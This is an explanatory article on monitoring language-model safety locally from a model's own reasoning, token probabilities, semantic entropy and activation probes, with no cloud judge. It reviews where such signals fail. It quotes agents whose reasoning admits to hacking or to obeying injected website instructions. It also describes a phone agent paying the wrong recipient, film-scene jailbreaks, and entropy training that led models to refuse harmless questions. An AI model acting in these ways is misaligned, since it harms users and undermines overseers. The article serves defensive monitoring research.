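# Monitoring a language model's safety from its own reasoning and uncertainty, without a cloud judge model

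## Why do without a judge model, and what a local monitor can see

Training makes a language model's false and harmful outputs rarer but does not rule them out, so organisations that deploy a model usually add a check that runs while it is in use. The check is usually a second language model, called the judge, which reads the first model's output and assesses whether it is acceptable. Many judges are larger than the model they check and run on another company's servers, so each output has to be sent over the network before anyone can rely on it. Researchers have begun to ask how much of this setup is necessary, since the monitored model already produces evidence about itself: the reasoning it writes before answering, the probability it gave each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote, and the confidence it states when asked.

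### From answer to alarm

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the general setup. As the model answers a user's request, a judge reads the request and the answer so far and returns a score, such as the probability that the answer is safe. The system raises an alarm at the first step k where the score s_k is below a fixed threshold λ. If no score falls below λ, the answer goes through unchanged. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole turn of a conversation. If the judge reads only finished answers, there is just one step.

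How to respond to an alarm is a separate decision. The system can cut the answer short, hand the case to a stronger judge or call in a person. The rule doesn't require the score to come from a second model. Schirmer and colleagues also apply it to the answering model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect.

Some judges are guard models, trained only to classify prompts, reasoning or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a set-up in which a guard model assesses each response before the user sees it. Other judges monitor agents, which are models that use tools to browse, run code, send messages or move money. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says such monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies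 that nobody sanctioned. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly give this job to a language model, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

Large developers use several layers of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that begins with activation probes, which are small classifiers that take the numbers inside the network as input. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. OpenAI therefore already uses a signal from inside the monitored model, but as a first layer with judges after it.

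### Reasons to leave the cloud

The most obvious objection to a cloud judge is privacy, because the judge must receive everything it checks. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) studies agents that operate a phone by tapping through its screens. Existing guards for such agents send every screen to a remote provider, including those showing payments, messages and medical records. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* cites the American health privacy law, HIPAA, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation as reasons for hospitals to run models behind their own firewall. If a hospital did this but sent each answer to a cloud judge, patient data would still leave its network.

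A cloud judge also needs a network connection. *Less Is More* (2026) describes small language models running inside a production Android game, where no data leaves the phone and the game works offline. A remote judge would remove both properties. The models' outputs still need checking, though, because the models often broke the required output format and ignored constraints.

Schirmer and colleagues note that an external judge also adds a second pass of computation at every step. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* puts the resources needed for a model paired with a guard at about twice those for the model alone. A data centre can provide them, but a phone often can't because its memory is fixed.

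Delay is a weak reason to move a judge model from the cloud to the phone. Zhang and colleagues criticize cloud guards for delay, since a phone agent must wait for a verdict before each action. But their own guard took a median of 4.7 seconds per verdict on a phone chip, compared with 5.1 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud. Most of the wait seems to come from running a judge, wherever it runs.

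University Medicine Magdeburg, a German hospital, opened a language model on its own server to staff on 3 March 2025, with data protection as a main reason. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 322 employees registered. The model was Llama 3.2-Vision with 90 billion parameters, whose weights Meta publishes for anyone to run. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 card with 80 GB of memory and produced about 25 tokens a second. Of the 91 people who completed a survey, 57 used the system at least once a week. But 34 criticised the quality of its answers, and 12 of those mentioned false answers such as invented references. Health care staff were also the group most likely to use it for decision support, where an invented reference can cause serious harm.

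Running the model on site dealt with the data problem but not the reliability problem. It also shifted responsibility for safety from the model's provider to whoever deploys it, as *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) observes of small local models generally. Adding a second model is not easy on such hardware either. Ninety billion parameters take up about 45 GB even at four bits each, so a judge of the same size would not fit on the card beside the first model.

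A monitor can avoid the cloud and still use a judge model. The guard that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, is a separate model of about 2 billion parameters that judges each proposed action before it happens. It runs on the phone, so no screen contents leave the device, and it has no access to the agent's internal reasoning. Comparing the agent's token probabilities with a threshold uses the agent's own signals and needs no second model, local or remote. Privacy and offline use are reasons for either approach, but saving the resources a second model needs is a reason only for dropping the judge.

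### What is available locally

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can record four kinds of evidence about each output, beyond the output itself.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It is attractive as a safety signal because misbehaving agents often state openly in it what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) collects examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In most published work, another language model reads the trace, which brings back the judge. A local monitor would need a word list or a small classifier instead. A trace can also omit what mattered, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

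A monitor can use token probabilities without a second model to interpret them. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and one entry becomes the next token. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.98, which has a natural logarithm of −0.02. A half-remembered surname might get 0.05, or −3.0. Adding the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole sentence. A related measure, entropy, is −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens. It is close to zero when one candidate takes nearly all the probability and large when many share it. The model already computes the probabilities to generate text, so a monitor only has to save them.

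Stated confidence is how certain the model says it is, in words or numbers such as "80% sure", usually because it was prompted to. This requires only a few extra tokens, but the same model generates them, and nothing ensures that the stated confidence matches its underlying probabilities.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can learn from labelled examples which activation patterns accompany, say, a harmful request. Running a probe takes very little compute, but training one requires labelled data and access to the model's weights.

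Customers of a hosted model usually get much less. Activations stay on the host's servers with the weights. Many hosts return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Some return token probabilities for only the top few candidates, and others return none. The model's stated confidence is always available because it is part of the answer. Developers choose whether to show the reasoning trace, and Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation. They say that showing it would let users spot and report problems, but they fear that it would also push developers to train the trace to look safe, which could make it useless as evidence.

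### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Papers on monitoring use the word "unsafe" for at least three things. Schirmer and colleagues use a single variable for both incorrect and harmful outputs. This is fine for the mathematics, but their experiments needed separate judges. They used a model that scores steps in mathematical solutions to detect incorrect outputs, and judges including the guard model Llama Guard to detect harmful ones.

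A wrong answer contains an error of fact or logic. In the Magdeburg case, the request and the tone were innocent, but the references were invented. A harmful output is one that nobody should have received, such as working instructions for making a poison, and being accurate makes it more harmful.

An agent misbehaves through its actions, and may do so without producing an objectionable sentence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a money transfer that the user has authorised. At the second step, the agent looks up the recipient's number in WhatsApp, but at the sixth it selects a different recipient. It presses Send at the eighth step and Confirm at the ninth, which commits the money. Each tap looks ordinary by itself, so a monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the sixth step with the second. A monitor that sees just the last few screens cannot make that comparison, because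 the number is no longer on any of them.

Even within one of these meanings, the wrong step can be labelled unsafe. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier guards for phone agents because their training data could label opening an app as unsafe when the harm came only later. A guard trained on such data then rejects harmless tasks that begin the same way. Zhang and colleagues instead label as unsafe the action that commits the agent to the harm, and separately mark the steps during which blocking is justified.

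A model's own signals mostly measure its uncertainty, which has no fixed relation to harm. A model whose safety training has failed may write a phishing email in a bank's name fluently, with a high probability on nearly every token. When asked to name a kitten, the same model may spread its probability over hundreds of candidates, all of them harmless. A monitor that flags low token probabilities would then miss the phishing email and flag the kitten names. For a half-remembered date or an invented reference, low token probability is at least a relevant signal.

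### Counting alarms

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold:

- False alarm rate = safe outputs flagged ÷ all safe outputs
- Recall = unsafe outputs flagged ÷ all unsafe outputs

Schirmer and colleagues refer to recall as "power". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for language models that monitor misbehaviour, reports the miss rate, which is one minus recall. If a monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below λ, a higher λ increases both recall and the false alarm rate, so either figure means little without the other.

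AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random unsafe case as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues report 0.723 for a check on invented facts, which means the check ranks about 72 of every 100 such pairs correctly. AUROC is useful for comparing signals, but it includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags 40% of safe outputs.

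In deployment somebody has to pick one threshold, and the usual tool is a calibration set of labelled examples. One method that Schirmer and colleagues apply, conformal risk control, works as follows. Let n be the number of safe examples, R(λ) the share of them that the monitor flags, and ε the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. The method takes the largest λ for which

n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε.

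The second term corrects for chance error in a small sample. Because of this term, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled safe examples, even if the monitor flags none of them. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if the examples resemble live traffic.

When unsafe outputs are rare, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A monitor with 80% recall catches 800 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only about 7% of its 10,790 alarms are right. Catching all 1,000 unsafe outputs would raise that share to only 9%. For half its alarms to be right at 80% recall, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08%, which by the formula for λ requires at least about 1,250 safe examples.

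The share of alarms that are right has a name, precision, and it depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) guards against it by reporting precision at an assumed 8% of unsafe cases. The figure is really an estimate of how many user requests are malicious, which the paper uses as the nearest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. With recall still at 80% and false alarms at 1%, the results are:

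| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99% |
| 8% (the assumption in *PreAct-Bench*) | 87% |
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 7% |

*PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unsafe cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. This monitor passes comfortably when 8% of cases are unsafe, but falls far short when only one in a thousand is.

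The base rate also differs between kinds of failure. Wrong answers are common. Schirmer and colleagues found that on a standard set of mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and the much weaker Mistral-7B only 26%. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 90% of the alarms from the example monitor would be correct. Harmful outputs and agent misbehaviour are presumably far rarer in ordinary traffic, so a monitor that does well on mathematical errors could have the same recall and false alarm rate for these failures and still raise mostly false alarms.

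The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, 10,790 alarms take about 900 hours. If an alarm makes the model reconsider, a false one can spoil a sound answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates the break-even precision for reasoning steps, at which the gain from interrupting real errors equals the damage from interrupting sound steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 56% to 59% of the flags had to be right, depending on the mode of intervention; in another case fewer than 30% sufficed. A monitor whose flags are right 7% of the time falls short of both. But Korbak and colleagues note that even a high false alarm rate can be tolerable when generating a new response takes little computation. Rerunning all 10,790 flagged outputs would add about 1% to the computation for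 the million.

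## Token probabilities as a sign that an answer is wrong

Wrong answers are the unsafe failure most plausibly linked to token probabilities. A model tends to put most of its probability on one continuation when a fact appeared often in its training data, and to spread it over several when it has to guess. A monitor based on this pattern has to score each token and combine the scores into one number for the whole answer.

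The simplest token score is the log-probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, also uses the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have written. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their terms in the sum are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, so H is 0.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all three are equally likely, H is 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three options.

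A token can have a low log-probability even when entropy is low, because entropy is calculated from the whole distribution and log-probability only from the token drawn. Models usually choose the next token by a weighted random draw, so with the first of these distributions, a model will sometimes write one of the 5% candidates. That token's log-probability is −3.0, which looks alarming, but the entropy is still only 0.39.

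Both are exact on a local machine, but customers of a hosted model may have to approximate the entropy because providers return only part of the distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI and DeepSeek and treated the rest as one extra token, which slightly underestimates the entropy.

### From tokens to a whole answer

The log-probability of a whole answer falls with every token, which makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. The usual correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, giving a mean per token. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is the exponential of minus this mean, so it ranks answers identically. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) concede in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that dividing by length has had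 some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

The mean can hide a single low-probability token in a long answer, which is a weakness for monitoring. In the invented examples below, the token with a probability of 0.05 could be the surname in a made-up reference.

| Answer | Mean log-probability | Lowest log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all at 0.98 | −0.020 | −0.02 |
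| 200 tokens, one at 0.05 and the rest at 0.98 | −0.035 | −3.00 |
| 200 tokens, all at 0.96 | −0.041 | −0.04 |
| 5 tokens, one at 0.05 and the rest at 0.98 | −0.615 | −3.00 |

If we judge by the mean token probability, the long answer with the doubtful surname looks safer than one in which every token has a probability of 0.96. Using the lowest token probability instead picks out the surname. But harmless surprises, such as an unusual first word in a sentence, can also have a low probability, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

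*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages confidence over overlapping spans of tokens in a long reasoning trace, then scores the trace by its least confident span or by its final portion. The span length must be chosen. The original work used 2,048 tokens, while *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64 for shorter problems. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that such scores recover only part of the information about correctness and are more sensitive to design choices than an estimator trained on the whole sequence of confidence values.

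Another option is to change the token score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each distribution is from a uniform one. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V entries,

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary entry j at position i. With a vocabulary of three, the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) scores 0.93 and the uniform one scores 0. Every entry has the same weight, however improbable it is, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the model pushes the candidates it rejects.

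Kang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each problem in a mathematics set 64 times, and used each measure to pick the best answer. Only self-certainty kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 32 and 64. The other measures favoured longer answers. Perplexity also gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer, often because the model was repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities.

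Even so, choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than choosing the most common answer. Across four test sets in mathematics and code, average accuracy was 47.9% for the first usable answer, 52.7% for the answer with the highest self-certainty and 56.2% for the most common answer. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) got better results by applying self-certainty to individual reasoning steps, which matched or beat a majority vote in several comparisons with similar numbers of tokens. All these experiments ranked answers to the same question, but a monitor has to apply one threshold to answers to different questions. This is harder because some questions produce low probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

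For models that reason at length, it is unclear even whether low confidence predicts a wrong answer or a right one. *Deep Think with Confidence* treats a sharp drop in confidence, with repeated tokens such as "wait" and "however", as a sign of errors to come. But *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that in most cases, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained fewer low-confidence steps than reasoning that ended in a right one, possibly because hesitation sometimes accompanies a useful check. An operator would have to test what low confidence predicts in their own model before setting a threshold on it.

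### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to word it. A model asked for the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". If it splits its probability evenly among the three, the entropy of the first token is 1.10 nats, although every continuation leads to the same correct answer. A monitor using this entropy would measure the same uncertainty if the model were split evenly between three cities.

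Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c runs over the meanings.

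A simpler variant does not use token probabilities and sets P(c) to the share of samples in each group. If ten samples fall into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. This variant performed about as well as the full one, and it works with hosted models that return only text.

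The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on may name the right mutation in one run and a neighbouring one in the next. The main test covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the same kind of samples and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

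The method can put compatible answers in separate groups and report a confabulation. This happened with a question about the launch date of a British satellite service, where some samples gave only the year and others the exact day. Long answers need extra work because two biographies of the same person may differ simply in which facts they mention. For these, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy for each question separately.

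The grouping step also reintroduces a second model. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, a cloud model, to decide whether one answer implied another, but they also tested DeBERTa-large, a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters that could run locally. This task is easier than a judge model's because it doesn't require deciding whether an answer is true. For multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers, comparing the text is enough.

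### The price of sampling

Sampling usually takes more of the computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it takes five to ten times as much as generating a single answer. This weakens much of the case for dropping the judge model, since a judge of the same size could well use less computation to read the answer once. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and gets the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but that still means about six samples where the original method used ten.

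Kossen and colleagues instead train a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. They generate one answer to each training question and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict that label. Once trained, it needs only the activations from one answer, or those at the last token of the question, which let it flag a question before the model has written anything.

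Training such a probe doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, so a hospital could use its own staff's questions. Setting an alarm threshold for errors would still require some marked answers. In the experiments, these probes worked better on new kinds of questions than probes trained directly on correctness, but not as well as full sampling. They also share a limit of the measure they are trained to predict, because if the model repeats the same mistake in all ten samples, the training label is "low" even though the answer is wrong.

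### Uncertainty that has nothing to do with ignorance

High uncertainty can also come from the question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three matched questions, which human annotators checked. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second has several, any of which is acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacks essential information, such as which building "that building" refers to when asking when it was constructed, so the only acceptable response is to ask for clarification.

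The study applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Its main metric rejects the most uncertain answers first and tracks the quality of those that remain. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than rejecting at random, and 1 means it rejected answers in the ideal order. Three of the measures scored as follows, averaged over the models:

| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
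|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |

All 16 measures did worse on average on questions that weren't of the first type, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several correct answers, a model can look too uncertain. If it divides its probability equally among N correct answers, each gets 1/N, and the uncertainty score is log N. For the two factions, the score is 0.69 nats, even if the model would never give a wrong answer. Semantic entropy has the same problem because the two answers differ in meaning.

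Ambiguous questions make a model look too certain. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. An uncertainty threshold low enough to catch these answers would also flag many good ones. Asking the user what they meant would be better than rejecting the answer.

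On questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy performed about the same as the two measures that need only a single answer. This result is much less favourable to semantic entropy than that of Farquhar and colleagues. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since the newer study asked for short answers without any introduction, which left less variation in wording for semantic entropy to remove. An operator may therefore gain little from generating ten samples when the answers are brief and factual.

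### Very small models

Phones and laptops often run models much smaller than those in these studies. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma3-1B, which have between 360 million and 1 billion parameters. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), sentence completion (HellaSwag), school science at two levels of difficulty (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). Mudgal matched the small models with larger ones in seven pairs, giving 35 combinations of model pair and task.

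In 32 of the 35, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, so no entropy threshold could separate them. The models tended to reply with a letter or a single word and gave it a probability above 0.999.

Sampling still revealed disagreement. On one HellaSwag question, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which correctly answered B. The largest gains came from pairing SmolLM2-360M with Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. That pair's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 15% to 65% when the system used semantic entropy to choose which questions to pass on, but only to 35% when it used token entropy.

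These gains overstate how well semantic entropy detects errors. If a system sends most questions to a better model, accuracy will rise even if it chooses them badly, and on HellaSwag this pair sent 80% of them to the larger model. None of the seven approaches Mudgal compared sent the same share of questions at random, which would have separated the value of the signal from that of the larger model. Each pairing was also tested on only 20 to 50 questions, so one question could move a result by up to five percentage points. Semantic entropy gave the best accuracy in 13 of the 35 pairings, and using the small model alone was best in 11.

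The two main findings are also hard to reconcile. If a model gives the letter D a probability above 0.999, five random draws should almost always produce five Ds. Mudgal explains that the model is sure of each token but unsure of the answer, but when the answer is a single letter, being sure of the token means being sure of the answer. Perhaps the two measurements used different prompts or recorded the probabilities at different stages. Until someone replicates the near-zero entropies, they are weak evidence that small models' token probabilities are useless in general, but they are a good reason to check those probabilities on the actual model and task before relying on them.

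Gemma3-1B failed in a different way. Its semantic entropy was close to zero on every task, even on questions it got wrong, so the system had no signal to pass those questions to the larger model. With Gemma3-4B as the larger model, average accuracy fell by 3 points.

### Mistakes that look certain

Gemma's errors were consistent, and every measure discussed so far has trouble detecting consistent errors. A probability describes how strongly a model favours an output, not how likely the output is to be true. Toney-Wails and Wails show this with questions that have no single right answer. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin ten times each, and both answered "heads" every time. GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of at least 0.999. The entropy was under 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

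A model may also learn a factual misconception as firmly as the truth if its training data repeats it. Its token probabilities will then be high and its samples consistent. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help with such systematic errors.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, estimate how common such errors are. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each one in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They classed the original mistake as recoverable if any version produced the correct answer, and as a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. "Persistent error" is a clearer name for the second kind, because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the reverse.

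When the prompts demanded an answer, 36% of the mistakes were persistent. When one of the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", only 4% were, because the model expressed doubt about most of the others at least once. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, 50.4% of the remaining persistent mistakes and 35.9% of the recoverable ones, though results varied widely between detectors. These figures suggest that out of 100 mistakes, the detectors would miss about 23 recoverable ones but only about two persistent ones.

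### Radiology: 34 local models and 200 questions

The balance matters more when a confident mistake could injure someone. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with downloadable weights, from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance whether choosing each option could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. A wrong answer that could do so counts as a high-risk error. These labels involve judgement, and a second, less experienced radiologist agreed with only about 60% of them.

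Each model answered under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, it saw only the question and the options. In the clean-evidence condition, it also saw an explanation, typically about 32 words long, by a radiologist who knew the correct answer. No hospital could supply such explanations in practice, so this condition gives an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. The conflict condition added one distracting sentence to the explanation. The other three conditions used material from the reference site Radiopaedia: retrieved text, a report compiled by a multi-step retrieval system, or as much text as the model could take in.

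The study measured confidence by agreement across samples. Most models answered each question 20 times, while three of the more expensive ones did so three or five times. For a question with m options,

confidence = 1 − H / log(m + 1),

where H is the entropy of the answers and the extra 1 allows for replies that name no option. Since the answers are letters, this is semantic entropy turned upside down and scaled to run from 0 to 1. With four options, 20 identical answers give 1.00, a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.88, and a split of 18 to 2 gives just under 0.80.

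The table gives averages over the 34 models for five of the conditions. The last column counts wrong answers on risky options with at least 0.80 confidence, which Wind and colleagues call dangerous overconfidence.

| Condition | Confidence when correct | Confidence on high-risk errors | High-risk errors, share of all answers | Dangerous overconfidence, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
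| Closed-book | 94.9% | 87.8% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 98.5% | 85.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 98.3% | 88.3% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 96.8% | 93.0% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 91.6% | 81.4% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

When models answered closed-book, their average confidence in a high-risk error was about what a model gets when 19 of its 20 answers agree. Clean evidence raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and removed most of the high-risk errors, but models were almost as confident in those that remained. Multi-step retrieval raised accuracy to 78.1% but was worse for monitoring than no retrieval, because it narrowed the gap in confidence from 7.1 points to 3.8. Every model received the same compiled report, and a misleading report could easily push all of a model's samples towards the same wrong option.

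If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 0.80 to a doctor, the check would miss about 80 of the roughly 120 high-risk errors in 1,000 closed-book answers. With clean evidence, it would miss about 16 of roughly 26. These figures are rough because the study counted high-risk errors from a single answer but dangerous overconfidence from the majority of the samples.

At most about a quarter of correct closed-book answers could be flagged, because they averaged 5.1 points below full confidence and an answer is flagged only if it is more than 20 points below. That would mean up to 190 false alarms among the 735 correct answers, to catch 40 dangerous answers. A stricter threshold would catch more errors in which the samples disagree, but no threshold would catch an error that all 20 samples share.

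A more accurate model doesn't remove this limit, because across models and conditions, higher accuracy went with higher confidence in the wrong answers. The dangerous errors were concentrated in particular questions. On the worst one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Wind and colleagues also combined models in groups of three. In the closed-book condition, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, so checking whether different models agree would have missed those errors.

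## Token probabilities as a sign that an output is harmful

Safety training may lower the token probabilities of harmful outputs. Harmful text has no general reason to have low probabilities, since a model can write a phishing email without being uncertain. But developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that answers one is departing from its training. If this departure spreads the model's probability over more tokens, a monitor could detect harmful outputs from probabilities the model has already computed.

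### The argument from refusals

The argument has four steps:

1. In safety training, a model learns to answer many different harmful requests with a small set of similar phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
2. Once the model has begun such a phrase, the next token is easy to predict. Refusals therefore have low entropy.
3. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful request past the safety training, for example by presenting it as a scene in a film. The model then writes a kind of answer that its training discouraged, while refusing remains a plausible alternative. This raises the entropy.
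4. Among replies to harmful requests, high entropy is therefore a sign that the model complied.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, express the first two steps as a formula. For a harmful request q, the probability of a reply o is roughly

P(o | q) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ P(o | r),

where r runs over the refusal templates the model has learned and αᵣ is the weight of each. Suppose a model has three fixed templates of 20 tokens each and uses them equally often. The only uncertainty is which template it will use, which comes to log 3 = 1.10 nats for the whole reply, or 0.055 nats per token.

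To test the argument, Shen and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four chat models and averaged the entropy over all tokens in each reply. Harmful answers had higher average entropy than refusals on all four models.

| Model | Mean entropy, refusals | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.015 | 0.569 |
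| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.580 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.938 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.828 | 0.476 |

The pattern also appears in individual tokens. Entropy was lowest on those that express refusal or name a risk, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", and highest on those that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "steps".

Shen and colleagues also trained the models to produce low-entropy replies, without telling them which replies were safe. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B withstood rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. When they rewarded high entropy instead, the share fell to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. But with longer training, the models also began to refuse some harmless questions, so low entropy seems to go with refusing, whether or not the request is harmful.

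### From a gap in averages to an alarm

A difference in averages doesn't say how many harmful answers a monitor would catch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic gives an upper limit. It is the largest gap, at any entropy value, between the share of refusals below that value and the share of harmful answers below it. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the mean entropy exceeds a threshold t, this gap is also the difference between its recall and its false alarm rate. For every threshold, therefore,

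recall(t) ≤ false alarm rate(t) + KS.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, recall can be at most about 58% on Llama-3.1-8B and 31% on Llama-3.2-3B. The limit is 54% for the smaller Qwen model and 49% for the larger one.

Actual recall is probably well below these limits, because the gap between recall and the false alarm rate may be widest at a threshold with many more false alarms. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a KS statistic of 0.57 could come from a threshold with 77% recall and a 20% false alarm rate, and the gap would then be smaller at stricter thresholds.

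The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the average entropies of refusals and harmful answers, divided by their typical spread. As a rough illustration, if both sets of entropies followed bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 1.015 would give a recall of only about 9% at a 1% false alarm rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, the recall would be 4%.

The bell curves are clearly wrong in detail. With the spread implied by the effect size, about a quarter of refusals on Llama-3.1-8B would have negative entropy, which is impossible. The curves also predict a KS statistic of 0.39, but the measured value is 0.569, so the two groups are easier to separate than the illustration assumes, at least at the best threshold. For this model, the published figures establish only that recall at 1% false alarms is at most 58%, and it could be far lower.

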